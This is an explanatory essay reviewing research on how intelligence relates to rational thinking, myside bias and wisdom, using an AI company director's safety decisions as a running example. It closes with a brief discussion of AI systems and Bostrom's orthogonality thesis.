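People discussing whether AI systems could be rational sometimes quote a figure of 0.3 for the link between intelligence and rationality. John Vervaeke, who applies the distinction between the two to AI in *What AI Can Never Be* (2025), gives the number in an earlier lecture, *What is Rationality?*, episode 41 of *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*. He says the correlation is "at best 0.3", which means that intelligence and rationality share at most 9 percent of their variance.

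If 0.3 were the shared variance, the correlation would be about 0.55, almost the same as Burgoyne and colleagues found. Confusing correlation with shared variance can therefore make a weak link look fairly strong. Specialists make this mistake too. Ritchie writes at one point in his review that the CART shares "over two thirds" of its variance with intelligence tests, but that figure seems to be the unsquared correlation of 0.695.

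Vervaeke's figure is about right for single problems. Stanovich and West put the correlations for many probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. But "at best" is wrong for broader measures, where the correlations run from about 0.50 to 0.70. If scores follow a bell curve, about a quarter of people with an IQ of 130 are less rational than average when the correlation is 0.3, and about a tenth when it is 0.54. Vervaeke also concludes that intelligence is necessary for rationality but far from sufficient. A modest correlation supports the claim that it is far from sufficient, but can't show that it is necessary.

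How strongly intelligence correlates with rational thinking depends partly on the design of the experiment. Suppose researchers want to know whether people judge an operation differently when they read that 90 percent of patients survive than when they read that 10 percent die. They can show everyone both descriptions or show each description to a different group. Stanovich and West report that when university students see only one version, several classic errors, including framing effects and base-rate neglect, are "quite independent of intelligence". Intelligent people may do better when they see both versions partly because they notice that the two answers should match. Outside the laboratory, someone reading a risk assessment usually sees only one version, so the higher correlations in experiments that show both may overstate how much intelligence protects people from these errors.

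### What accounts for the rest?

In Stanovich's model, thinking dispositions account for much of the remaining variation. His paper with Toplak, *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (2023), argues that rationality is a broader concept than intelligence because it depends on dispositions as well as ability. Dispositions would explain little beyond intelligence if the people with good dispositions were simply the intelligent ones.

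Intelligent people are only slightly more inclined to enjoy and seek out demanding thought. Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025) pooled studies of this trait in *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*. It correlated at 0.23 with general intelligence among 8,479 people and at only 0.18 with fluid intelligence among 25,367. The correlation with crystallized intelligence was slightly higher, at 0.26, perhaps because people who like thinking learn more.

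Dispositions do predict rational thinking, but estimates of how well vary. *Testing the validity and reliability of the Matching Familiar Figures Test-2021* (2022) reports a correlation of 0.36 between open-minded thinking and performance on a set of heuristics-and-biases problems. In the CART research, according to Scattered Thoughts, a questionnaire on open-mindedness predicted the total score better than scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. That is remarkable for a self-report questionnaire, and the blog raises the possibility that the result reflects education or studiousness instead. In an earlier study by West and colleagues, dispositions explained only another 3 percent of the variance in rational thinking after SAT scores were taken into account.

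Some of what looks like a disposition may also be an ability. Burgoyne and colleagues found that control of attention correlated at 0.49 with rationality. When they accounted for it, the correlation between rationality and fluid intelligence fell from 0.56 to 0.32. A person who blurts out "10 cents" may be willing to think again but bad at suppressing the first answer. This finding is less secure than their main one, because their measures of attention and fluid intelligence initially correlated so highly (0.93) that they had to leave out one attention task to tell the two apart.

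How much evidence people demand may matter too. Jackson and colleagues found in 2016 that the people who did best on reasoning problems had higher fluid intelligence, became confident more slowly and needed more evidence before deciding. Together, these three characteristics explained why people who did well on one kind of reasoning problem tended to do well on others.

### Decisions outside the laboratory

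The best support for measuring rationality separately comes from a different test. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff studied decision-making competence with a set of tasks that overlaps heavily with the CART. Burgoyne and colleagues report that scores correlated at 0.61 with Raven's matrices and at 0.50 with reading comprehension. Low scorers reported more bad outcomes in their own lives that better decisions might have prevented, even after the researchers took fluid intelligence into account. The same researchers later linked low competence to bankruptcy and other troubles.

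This is the kind of evidence Ritchie asked for, although it concerns a different test from the CART. But Raven's matrices measure intelligence imperfectly, so two people with the same score may still differ in intelligence, and that difference could account for some of the bad outcomes. We also don't know whether poor decision-making causes them. Someone in serious debt may do badly on a decision test because she is worried and tired. Stanovich told Hale that the book links each subtest to some real-life outcome, but that researchers still have to find out whether the links are causal.

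### Can people learn to think rationally?

If rational thinking depends partly on mindware, teaching should improve it. Stanovich thinks it can, and the Association for Psychological Science reports his complaint that schools don't teach these skills. In the interview with Visser, he considers whether coaching would spoil a test like the CART. A history teacher who drills pupils on the Second World War because it will be in the exam may raise their marks without improving their general knowledge of history. But a teacher who prepares children for an early reading test by teaching them the sounds of letters is also teaching them to read. Stanovich believes most of the CART is like the reading test, because someone who has learned always to look for base rates has become more rational.

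The evidence for this is much weaker than the argument. Students in later years of university scored higher on the CART than those in earlier years, but the two groups may differ in other ways, partly because some weaker students have dropped out. Statistical training made little difference to how people answered the subtler version of the Linda problem. *Evidence-based scientific thinking and decision-making in everyday life* (2024) found that about 60 percent of participants made at least one error on each of two kinds of probability problem, and cites earlier research in which such errors persisted even after training. A convincing trial would randomly assign people to a course and examine their decisions months later, without telling them they are being tested.

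That last condition matters because people can learn a rule without learning to notice when they need it. Scattered Thoughts makes this complaint about the CART. Anyone with the relevant education can see what most of its questions are testing, so a good score shows that someone can apply Bayes' rule when prompted, but not that they will think to use it in a meeting. In that respect the CART measures maximal capacity, much as an intelligence test does, which may be one reason the two correlate so highly.

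Teaching is also better at filling gaps in knowledge than at removing false beliefs. Stanovich doubts that lessons in logic or probability would help people much if they already believe elaborate falsehoods, because their problem is "too much mindware—not too little".

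## Does intelligence protect people from favouring their own side?

Most problems in tests of rational thinking, such as the Linda problem, give people no reason to prefer one answer. When people do care about the answer, they are prone to myside bias, which means judging evidence and arguments in favour of what they already believe or want. Someone who has spent ten years and a great deal of other people's money on an AI system would strongly want it to be safe, so her skill at neutral puzzles may be a poor guide to how fairly she will read a report on its dangers.

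Intelligent people do better on most neutral puzzles, but they seem barely better than others at avoiding myside bias. One influential experiment suggested that good reasoners are more partisan than other people, but that claim has held up much less well.

### Abortion, smoking and a dangerous car

In 2007 Stanovich and West reported two experiments that tested 1,484 university students on questions in which their habits and loyalties gave them a stake. Across eight comparisons, they found very little evidence that the more able students were less biased. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013), in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, describe the pattern in this study and a later one. Smokers were less likely than others to acknowledge the harm of second-hand smoke, and people who drank more were less likely to acknowledge the risks of alcohol. George W. Bush's voters were more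 likely than John Kerry's to think that invading Iraq had made the United States safer from terrorism. The bias was not smaller in the higher-ability group for any of the 15 such beliefs the researchers examined.

The later study, from 2008, reported three experiments with more than 1,200 participants. In one task, students stated their position on abortion and then graded four paragraphs that experts had judged about equally good. Two gave arguments on both sides, one argued only for abortion and one only against. According to *Myside bias*, an online guide to the task, a student's bias score is the grade she gave the paragraph arguing only for her side, minus the grade she gave the one arguing only against it. Students clearly favoured their own side, and those with higher cognitive ability did so just as much as the others.

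In another experiment, some American participants read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other car in a crash, and 78 percent said that the United States should ban it. Others read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car for which it was true, and only 51 percent said that Germany should ban it. This gap of 27 percentage points was just as large among participants of above-average ability as among the rest. The experiment appeared in a 2008 paper on thinking biases. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Keith Stanovich and what IQ is good for* (2009), lists myside bias among many biases that were uncorrelated with cognitive ability.

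In the 1980s, the psychologist David Perkins found that when people list arguments on a controversial question, more intelligent people produce more arguments, but few of the extra ones support the other side. Paul Klaczynski and colleagues asked people to criticise flawed experiments whose results either supported or contradicted their opinions. People with greater verbal ability wrote better criticisms in both cases, but they were harsher on the results they disagreed with, to the same degree as people with less verbal ability.

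Intelligent people do have an advantage when someone tells them to set their beliefs aside. One logic problem asks people to assume that all things that are smoked are good for the health, and that cigarettes are smoked. More intelligent people are better at accepting that the absurd conclusion, that cigarettes are good for the health, follows logically. Stanovich, West and Toplak infer that intelligence helps people to put a belief aside but doesn't help them notice that they should. The difference between being told to do this and having to notice the need might explain why the CART's subtest on myside bias correlates with intelligence, although Stanovich calls the bias uncorrelated with it. Outside courtrooms, few people are told to set their beliefs aside before they weigh evidence.

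The main weakness of these studies is that nearly all the participants were university students. Their narrow range of ability lowers correlations, but probably not enough to explain results so close to zero. If ability and freedom from myside bias correlated at 0.30 in the whole population, and students' ability varied only 60 percent as much as everyone's, the correlation among students would still be about 0.19. Stanovich and West also report higher correlations for other kinds of reasoning, mostly from similar samples.

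The abortion task is also vulnerable to noise, because the difference between two grades is an unreliable measure of one person's bias. Noise matters less for the car and the 15 beliefs, where the researchers compared group averages. These studies could have missed a small advantage for intelligent people, but probably not a large one.

### Seeing bias in other people

People could correct for myside bias if they noticed it in themselves, but they see bias much more easily in others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich asked people how prone they and others were to a range of common biases. In an interview with the magazine Orbiter, *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?*, Stanovich says that participants with greater cognitive ability didn't have a smaller blind spot for any of the biases. If anything, theirs were slightly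 larger. The same was true of participants who described themselves as open-minded.

The New Yorker covered this research under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the magazine misread it. West and colleagues state twice in their paper that people with greater cognitive ability show *less* of most biases, though not of the blind spot.

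If intelligent people avoid most biases more often than their peers, they are partly right to rate themselves as less biased. That wouldn't apply to myside bias, where they have little or no advantage. West and colleagues also found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases, so admitting to a bias evidently isn't enough to get rid of it.

The bias blind spot may do more harm by making people less willing to listen to criticism. *Bias Blind Spot* (Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) introduced a questionnaire to measure it and found that people with high scores were more likely to ignore advice.

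### Skin cream and gun control

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, went further than Stanovich. He proposed that people who are good at reasoning use their skill to defend the beliefs of their political group, which would make them more biased than others. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults. They first measured each person's numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. Each participant then read about one invented experiment and chose the conclusion that its results supported. Some read about a new skin cream. The numbers, which *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* reproduces in its account of the problem, were these:

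| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Didn't use the cream | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The last column, which participants had to work out for themselves, shows that people who used the cream did worse than those who didn't. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that the cream would look effective to anyone who compared only 223 with 75, or 223 with 107. Other participants saw the same table with the headings "better" and "worse" swapped, so in their version the cream worked.

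The remaining participants saw the same four numbers in a table about gun control. The rows showed whether cities had banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had risen or fallen. In one version the ban was linked to less crime, as liberals tend to expect, and in the other to more crime, as conservatives tend to expect.

Fifty-nine percent of all participants got the problem wrong. In the skin-cream versions, numeracy helped and politics made no difference. About 75 percent of the most numerate tenth found the right answer in those versions, compared with only 57 percent in the gun-control versions. In the gun-control versions, people with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer if it fitted their politics than if it contradicted their politics. Among highly numerate people, the gap was 45 points.

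The gap grew because numeracy helped people mainly when the right answer suited them. When the table showed that crime had risen under the ban, a highly numerate conservative was 21 points more likely to get it right than a less numerate one. When it showed that crime had fallen, the advantage was only 3 points. For liberals the advantage was 32 points when the answer suited them and 11 when it didn't. Kahan and colleagues think that numerate people do the harder calculation only when a shortcut gives an unwelcome answer. But the estimate of how much the gap grew is imprecise, at 20 points with a margin of error of 16.

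Kahan and colleagues don't regard this behaviour as irrational. One citizen's opinion about guns has practically no effect on gun policy, but she could lose friends, trust and perhaps work if her group rejects that opinion. She therefore serves her own goals by believing what her group believes, which Kahan and colleagues call expressive rationality. In the terms used so far, she is instrumentally rational but epistemically irrational. This defence is much weaker for someone in power than for an ordinary voter. If the director deciding whether to release an AI system believes what her colleagues want to hear about its safety, patients may be harmed.

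Later attempts to reproduce the effect have mostly failed. The first dispute was over a study by Ballarini and Sloman, who were testing a way to reduce bias and reported in passing that they hadn't found the effect. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, questioned whether their study was a fair replication, and Kahan's team reported results similar to its original ones in a large online sample. Persson and colleagues then ran a large replication, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), and did not find good evidence for the effect. Preregistration means that researchers publish their plan of analysis before they collect the data, so they can't choose a method that happens to give the result they want.

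*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a 2024 article by philosophers, lists four studies that failed to find motivated numeracy, including this one, and concludes that the science is "hardly settled". In another of the four, Lind and colleagues gave Swedes a similar table about immigration and crime, and the more numerate participants were *less* biased. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) similarly reports that more numerate people judged two invented climate studies more evenly, although it remained unclear whether numeracy reduced the influence of their own attitudes.

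### When is it rational to favour what one already believes?

A deeper objection to Kahan's experiment is that people may be right to treat surprising evidence with more suspicion. Suppose the director is 90 percent confident, with good reason, that her system is safe. An outside team tests it. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the test is sound, in which case its result will be correct. Otherwise the test is flawed, and its result is no better than a coin toss.

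In 1,000 cases like this, the system would be safe in 900 and unsafe in 100. The tests would be sound in 800 cases, including 80 of the unsafe ones, where they would correctly report danger. The other 200 tests would be flawed, and half of them would report danger, which makes 100 more. So if the team reports danger, the chance that its test was sound is 80 in 180, or 44 percent. If it reports that the system is safe, the chance is 720 in 820, or 88 percent. The director should therefore trust the same test about twice as much when it agrees with her, and a psychologist who saw only her two ratings might accuse her of myside bias.

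But under Bayes' rule, the bad news should still lower her confidence that the system is safe from 90 percent to 50, because 90 of the 180 reports of danger concern systems that really are unsafe. If she dismisses the test and remains 90 percent confident, she is no longer following the rule. And if she started at 90 percent only because she wanted to release the system, her suspicion of the test is wishful thinking too, even if every later step is correct.

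None of this would justify a wrong answer about Kahan's table, because he asked what the numbers showed, not whether gun bans work. But people may confuse the two questions, and their expectations can also affect how carefully they check the table. People adding up a restaurant bill are more likely to check the sum if they get $4,000 than if they get a plausible total. Similarly, a numerate person who expects gun bans to reduce crime may look again at a table that seems to show the opposite, and she is more likely than a less numerate person to find the correct answer when she does. This would produce Kahan's pattern even without party loyalty.

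Kahan and colleagues' own data suggest that people's expectations affect their answers. Even participants with moderate politics were 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that crime had risen under the ban than when it showed that crime had fallen. The researchers hadn't predicted this and suggest that many people of all political views expected a ban not to work.

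Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2022) pressed this objection in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. In most such experiments, they argue, people's political loyalties go together with their existing beliefs about the facts, so either could explain the results. In three studies that measured those beliefs and controlled for them statistically, political loyalty still affected how people reasoned, but it didn't affect the better reasoners more. Better reasoning seemed instead to strengthen the influence of people's existing factual beliefs.

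The best single test is probably in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). The study used five contentious issues instead of one, and a large, nationally representative American sample, which avoids the problem with students. Participants read the tables more accurately when the right answer suited their politics, even after the researchers accounted for their prior beliefs. More numerate people were more accurate whether or not the answer suited them.

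This agrees with what Klaczynski found when people criticised experiments. Skilled reasoners make fewer mistakes on both sides of a question, but they still favour their own side. Numeracy is only one part of intelligence, so this isn't quite a test of Stanovich's claim in the general population. But it is a good reason to prefer the more able person, other things being equal, though not to assume that she is impartial.

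### What predicts less bias?

Actively open-minded thinking is a disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and take it seriously before reaching a conclusion. People who score high on questionnaires about it do better on many reasoning problems. One would expect them to show less myside bias too, since that bias is almost the opposite of this disposition.

The evidence that thinking dispositions protect people from favouring their own side is surprisingly weak. In their 2007 experiments, Stanovich and West found that myside bias was about as independent of thinking dispositions as it was of ability. Stanovich and Toplak, who developed one of the standard questionnaires on open-minded thinking, acknowledged in a 2023 paper on measuring it that it predicts most kinds of rational thinking but not the avoidance of myside bias, which they call a paradox. Enjoying demanding thought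 doesn't seem to help either. In the climate study, it made no difference to how much people's attitudes swayed them.

One possible reason is that the questionnaires ask people to describe themselves, and people with a blind spot will sincerely report that they welcome contrary evidence. Another is that people can be open-minded about most things but not about the few beliefs they care most about. Kahan and colleagues allow that some disposition may protect people from politically motivated reasoning, but they think few people have it and that it differs from numeracy, scientific knowledge and reflectiveness.

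Changing the task may work better than looking for unbiased people. Explicit instructions to set beliefs aside give able people a chance to use their ability, as they did in the logic problems. Clearer information may help too. *Motivated Numeracy*, a conference poster by Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson (2023), reports that people's conclusions about a politically charged numerical problem initially followed their ideology, but the bias fell significantly when they saw a simpler version.

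In the 2008 experiments, the strength and content of students' opinions predicted how biased they were, but their cognitive ability didn't. Part of this effect may be legitimate, because someone with good grounds for a strong belief should be harder to persuade. But the finding also suggests that a person who is fair-minded about one question may not be about another. For example, a candidate to run an AI company could judge arguments about abortion fairly because she has no strong opinion on it, but be unable to judge a critical report on the system she built fairly.

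## Are intelligent people wiser?

Intelligent people seem only slightly wiser than others. Wisdom includes knowing the limits of one's own view. For example, a wise founder might realise that she can't fairly judge a critical report on her own system, and ask someone else to read it. Intelligent people do a little better than others when researchers ask them to talk through a dilemma, but no better on questionnaires about how wisely they live. Intelligence is much more closely linked to rational thinking, but the tests of wisdom are also less convincing than the tests of rationality.

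### How researchers test wisdom

In the Berlin test, people think aloud about what someone facing a difficult problem in life should do and consider. Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes (1997), in *The Psychometric Location of Wisdom-Related Performance*, gave 125 adults three such problems: a good friend phones to say that he has decided to commit suicide, a teenage girl wants to leave home, and people look back on their lives and realise that they haven't achieved what they once planned.

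Ten trained raters read the transcripts. Each rater looked for only one of five criteria and scored every answer from 1 to 7, depending on how close it came to an ideal. Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, also used the problem about unfulfilled plans. They illustrate the criteria with model answers along these lines:

| Criterion | What a good answer might include |
|---|---|
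| Knowledge of facts | Old people often look back to find some meaning or pattern in their lives |
| Knowledge of strategies | It can help to think about what one did achieve, and why other plans failed |
| Awareness of context | A young person has more chances to change course than an old one |
| Awareness of different values | A goal that matters greatly to one person may mean nothing to another |
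| Awareness of uncertainty | Good advice is hard to give, even to people one knows well |

Raters give credit for how much a respondent considers, not for the conclusion. Someone who said only that such people should work harder would therefore score low on all five criteria, even if that were the right advice for the person in question.

Igor Grossmann's wise-reasoning interview uses more detailed conflicts. Participants read a newspaper article about a conflict in society, or a letter to an advice column about a personal one, and explain how they think it will develop and why. Suppose a man writes that his sister wants to sell their late mother's house and he wants to keep it. A participant who predicts that the sister will give in because she is wrong would score low. Trained coders would give another participant credit for considering why the sister needs the money, imagining several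 ways the quarrel could go, suggesting that they rent out the house for a year, and admitting to not knowing what the mother had promised.

Questionnaires are quicker because participants rate themselves. Monika Ardelt's questionnaire includes the statement "I always try to look at all sides of a problem", and the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale includes "I have overcome many painful events in my life". These statements are about what people are usually like, whereas a difficult dilemma in a laboratory prompts them to do their best.

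### Fools who think they are wise

Wise people may rate themselves too low on questionnaires because they know their faults, and fools may rate themselves too high because they don't. A fool who has never noticed himself ignoring someone else's side of an argument will readily agree that he always looks at all sides. If this happens often enough, fools could score higher than wise people. Ardelt tries to prevent this by including statements such as "ignorance is bliss", which may appeal to an unreflective person but lower his score if he agrees with them.

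Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023) looked for signs of this problem in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, a meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies. They found that people who tend to present themselves in a flattering light also rate themselves as wiser. The correlation was 0.27 for Ardelt's questionnaire, despite her precautions, and 0.10 for the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale.

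Narcissists, who should be among the least wise, also score suspiciously well on wisdom questionnaires. Narcissism correlated at 0.19 with self-rated wisdom and at -0.11 with scores on performance tests such as the Berlin test. Only four samples measured both narcissism and wisdom, so either correlation alone could be due to chance, but the difference between them probably isn't.

The Situated Wise Reasoning Scale reduces the problem by asking people to recall one specific conflict with a close friend and report, for example, how much they considered the other person's perspective. Scores were almost uncorrelated (0.01) with the tendency to give flattering answers, though people can still misremember how they behaved.

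### Three decades of results

Dong and colleagues collected 56 correlations between wisdom and intelligence from 17 samples. The last column of the table shows the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true averages that would fit the data.

| Comparison | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All wisdom tests with all intelligence tests | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.17 |
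| Performance tests of wisdom | 0.15 | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| Berlin test | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.28 |
| Grossmann's interview | 0.05 | -0.01 to 0.11 |
| Wisdom questionnaires | 0.03 | -0.05 to 0.11 |
| All wisdom tests with crystallized intelligence | 0.21 | 0.15 to 0.28 |
| All wisdom tests with fluid intelligence | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.13 |

Even on the Berlin test, wisdom and intelligence shared only about 5 percent of their variance. If scores follow a bell curve, about a third of people with an IQ of 130 would score below average on it. Selective publication probably did not distort the results much, because about two-fifths of the correlations came from unpublished work and averaged the same as the published ones.

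The questionnaire result could mean that intelligent people are no wiser than others in daily life, or that they are somewhat wiser but also more aware of their faults, so that the two effects cancel out. The overall figure of 0.12 includes these questionnaires, so 0.15 is a better estimate of how much wiser intelligent people are when they try.

In *The Ontogenetic Course and Multicomponent Nature of Wise Reasoning*, a thesis at York University in Canada, Darboh pooled 22 studies of wisdom and cognition and found a similar pattern. Wisdom had its most robust link with crystallized intelligence and a weaker one with fluid intelligence. Memory, attention and executive function (the ability to control one's own thinking) had no reliable link with wisdom.

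Crystallized intelligence may correlate more strongly with wisdom partly because of which tests were combined. If researchers who used the Berlin test were also more likely to measure vocabulary, the Berlin test's higher correlations would make crystallized intelligence look more important for wisdom in general. Dong and colleagues had too few studies to separate the two explanations.

They found a stronger correlation between wisdom and the personality trait of openness to new ideas and experiences (0.29). But much of the difference comes from questionnaires, in which people describe both their wisdom and their openness. The Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale even counts openness as part of wisdom. On the Berlin test, the correlations with openness (0.21) and intelligence (0.22) were nearly the same.

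Age had almost no correlation with wisdom (0.04). Darboh's thesis did find a positive link between age and wisdom across 52 studies, but its new study of 344 adults gives some reason for caution. The older participants rated themselves as wiser than the younger ones did, but they scored no higher on a test of general wisdom.

### Wisdom or a good vocabulary?

The Berlin test may favour people who know a lot and talk well. In Staudinger and colleagues' study, test scores correlated at 0.34 with vocabulary. Two of the test's five criteria assess knowledge, which is close to what tests of crystallized intelligence measure.

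Even a reputation for wisdom may depend partly on verbal ability. Glück and colleagues used newspapers and radio to ask people in the Austrian province of Carinthia to nominate anyone they considered particularly wise. They then compared 47 of the nominees with 123 other residents. The nominees had larger vocabularies but did no better on abstract reasoning puzzles. They were also more educated, as 38 percent had a university degree, compared with 13 percent of the other residents.

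But scores on the Berlin test also correlated at 0.29 with scores on Raven's matrices, which consist of shapes. Participants in Grossmann's interview also have to explain themselves in words, yet their scores had almost no correlation with intelligence. If fluency explained the Berlin correlation, it should have produced a similar one in Grossmann's interview. The Berlin correlation is more likely to exist because the raters give credit for knowledge, although different people took the two tests.

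Staudinger and colleagues found that intelligence tests explained 15 percent of the variance in wisdom scores, but only 2 percent that personality, creativity and thinking style didn't also explain. Intelligence may contribute more than that 2 percent, which leaves out any effect it has through the other traits. For example, intelligence might make people more creative, and creativity might help them think of wise advice.

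The Berlin test does seem to measure something that other tests miss. The researchers' 33 other measures together explained only about half of the variance in wisdom scores. Adding people's scores on two of the dilemmas to these measures explained another 7 to 25 percent of the variance in their scores on the third. This extra overlap between the dilemmas might reflect wisdom or a habit of giving long answers that mention many considerations.

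Dong and colleagues report these correlations without correcting for measurement error, which makes them all too low, but probably not by much. If the intelligence test and the Berlin wisdom test each had a reliability of 0.8, the correction would raise their correlation from 0.22 to 0.28 and their shared variance from 5 to 8 percent. The corrected correlation would reach 0.54, the latent correlation that Burgoyne and colleagues found between intelligence and rationality, only if the Berlin test's reliability were as low as about 0.2. Staudinger and colleagues report a reliability of 0.93 for the average over three dilemmas. Glück and colleagues used a single dilemma, and their pairs of raters correlated at only 0.47 to 0.72, so reliability is probably lower in many studies, but it is unlikely to be as low as 0.2. Correcting for measurement error would not help if a test consistently measures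 something other than wisdom.

### Is intelligence a necessary minimum?

Many researchers think that intelligence is necessary for wisdom but not sufficient. Someone who can't follow a complicated family dispute will struggle to give wise advice about it, but may still give bad advice even if they follow it easily. If this is right, a graph of wisdom against intelligence should look like a triangle. People of low intelligence would all have low wisdom scores, and very intelligent people's scores would range from low to high. The correlation could then be weak even though wisdom requires a certain amount of intelligence.

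*Intelligence and wisdom* describes a test of this idea that included 318 adolescents and adults. In a 2022 study, Mengxi Dong and Marc Fournier also looked for necessary conditions of wisdom. Dong and colleagues later wrote that both studies gave the idea some support.

In a small sample, a weak correlation can look like a minimum level of intelligence needed for wisdom. Suppose 125 people take the Berlin test, the true correlation with intelligence is 0.22, and there is no minimum. About 20 of them will have an IQ below 85, and each will have only about a 2 percent chance of being among the wisest 5 percent of the population. None of the 20 will be that wise in nearly two out of three such samples. The graph will then have an empty corner, as if great wisdom required an IQ of at least 85.

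Dong and colleagues go further in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), writing that wisdom requires only average intelligence and that "beyond that intelligence ceases to matter". The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because extra intelligence could still help people above the minimum. To support it, researchers would have to show that wisdom and intelligence are unrelated among people of above-average intelligence. The meta-analysis can't settle this, since it averages correlations over whole samples. An employer choosing among clever candidates would learn nothing about their wisdom from their intelligence scores if the claim is true, and probably very little even if it is false.

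### Are wise people happier?

Grossmann and colleagues argued in 2013 that wise reasoning is good for people in a way that intelligence isn't. In a random sample of Americans, those who reasoned more wisely about social conflicts were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships and lived longer. These links remained after the researchers controlled for verbal ability, personality and social background, whereas intelligence was not associated with well-being.

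Dong and colleagues' results are less encouraging. On average, scores on Grossmann's interview had a correlation of -0.01 with happiness and life satisfaction, with a confidence interval from -0.16 to 0.14. The correlation was 0.10 for the Berlin test and 0.33 for questionnaires, but people who present themselves as wise on a questionnaire may also present themselves as happy. A link between Ardelt's questionnaire and happiness is also unsurprising because, according to *Looking Beyond Linear*, she considers a high level of well-being a core characteristic of very wise people.

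Scores on performance tests were more clearly linked to personal growth and a sense of purpose (0.23). Wise people may therefore find their lives more meaningful without enjoying them much more. The 2013 result comes from one sample, and the average over several studies is close to zero, so it is weak evidence that wise reasoning makes people happier.

### Wiser about a friend's problems

King Solomon was famous for judging other people's disputes wisely but managed his own affairs badly. In 2014 Grossmann and Ethan Kross ran three experiments with 693 participants to test whether most people are like him in this respect. In one, people in long-term relationships imagined either that their own partner had been unfaithful or that a friend's partner had. Those who thought about the friend were more likely to recognise the limits of their knowledge, consider other perspectives and see the value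 of compromise.

The difference disappeared when participants took an outsider's view of their own problem. Older people needed this help as much as younger ones, since both reasoned less wisely about themselves. Practice may make it easier to take this view. *The Psychology of Wisdom*, a textbook, describes an experiment in which people trained themselves to reflect on their experiences in the third person. After a month they showed more intellectual humility and considered more viewpoints, while a control group didn't improve.

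Some people could still be wiser than others, even if everyone reasons worse about their own problems. Grossmann and Kross's experiments concern averages, so the person who gives the best advice to friends might also handle her own troubles better than most. But people who reason wisely in one situation often don't in the next, which is a more serious problem for the idea of a wise person. Dong and colleagues report only moderate correlations between how wisely the same people reason in different situations.

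Suppose the correlation between how wisely people reason in any two situations is 0.3. A single episode would then be a poor guide to how wisely someone usually reasons, but an average over ten episodes would have a reliability of 10 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 0.81. On this view, a wise person reasons wisely more often than most people do, but not always. Colleagues who have watched a candidate make dozens of difficult decisions would therefore have a much better basis for calling her wise than an interviewer who asks about one.

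The Berlin dilemmas concern strangers, and people may handle them better than they would handle their own problems. The director deciding whether to release her company's AI system has her own money and reputation at stake, so even an excellent score on the Berlin test would be weak evidence that she will decide wisely.

### Do the tests measure wisdom?

Critics have good reason to doubt that wisdom tests measure wisdom, since different tests correlate so weakly with each other. The Berlin wisdom test has a correlation of 0.25 with Ardelt's wisdom questionnaire, barely higher than its average correlation with intelligence tests.

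The choice of test can also change the conclusions. *Wisdom and value orientations* compares six measures of wisdom with people's personal values, such as benevolence and power. Scores on Ardelt's questionnaire had six statistically significant correlations with these values, while three of the other measures had none. A researcher who used only one test could therefore report either that wise people have distinctive values or that they don't, depending on the test.

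Some evidence supports the Berlin test. Staudinger and colleagues report that its scores correlated at 0.79 with the ratings laypeople gave the same answers using their own idea of wisdom, and that people with a reputation for wisdom regularly scored in the highest range. The raters and the people who nominated others as wise might share a mistaken stereotype of the thoughtful, educated speaker, but the scores at least match what many people mean by wisdom. Most of the samples in the meta-analysis came from Europe and North America, so it is less clear whether the scores would match what people elsewhere mean by it.

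There is even less evidence about real decisions. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether intelligent people who give wiser advice also act more wisely when they face such dilemmas themselves. For now, a high wisdom score mainly shows that someone can talk wisely about other people's lives. Research on decision-making competence has gone further by linking low scores to bankruptcy and other troubles. Wisdom researchers could similarly test people before they take up positions of responsibility, then record how often they consult those affected by their decisions, admit mistakes and change course in time.

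## Do the three come apart in AI systems?

Researchers can put an AI system through the same hard decision a hundred times, which they can't do with a human leader. So far, intelligence, rationality and wisdom seem to be less closely linked in AI systems than in people. In 2026, language models (the systems behind chatbots, which learn largely by predicting text) helped to solve famous problems in mathematics, yet most did no better than chance at telling which research proposals experts would prefer. It is less clear how much of this gap is due to a lack of judgement, because the work AI does best is also the easiest to mark.

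### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known argument that intelligence won't make a machine wise is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. So a machine could be far better than any human at all three and still have making paperclips as its only final goal.

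The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that clever machines will probably have bad goals, or that goals and intelligence will be unrelated in the machines people build. If developers were most careful about the goals of their most capable systems, goals and intelligence would be correlated and the thesis would still be true. The words "more or less" also allow exceptions. A very simple program can't pursue a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a machine whose goal is to be unintelligent won't stay intelligent for long.

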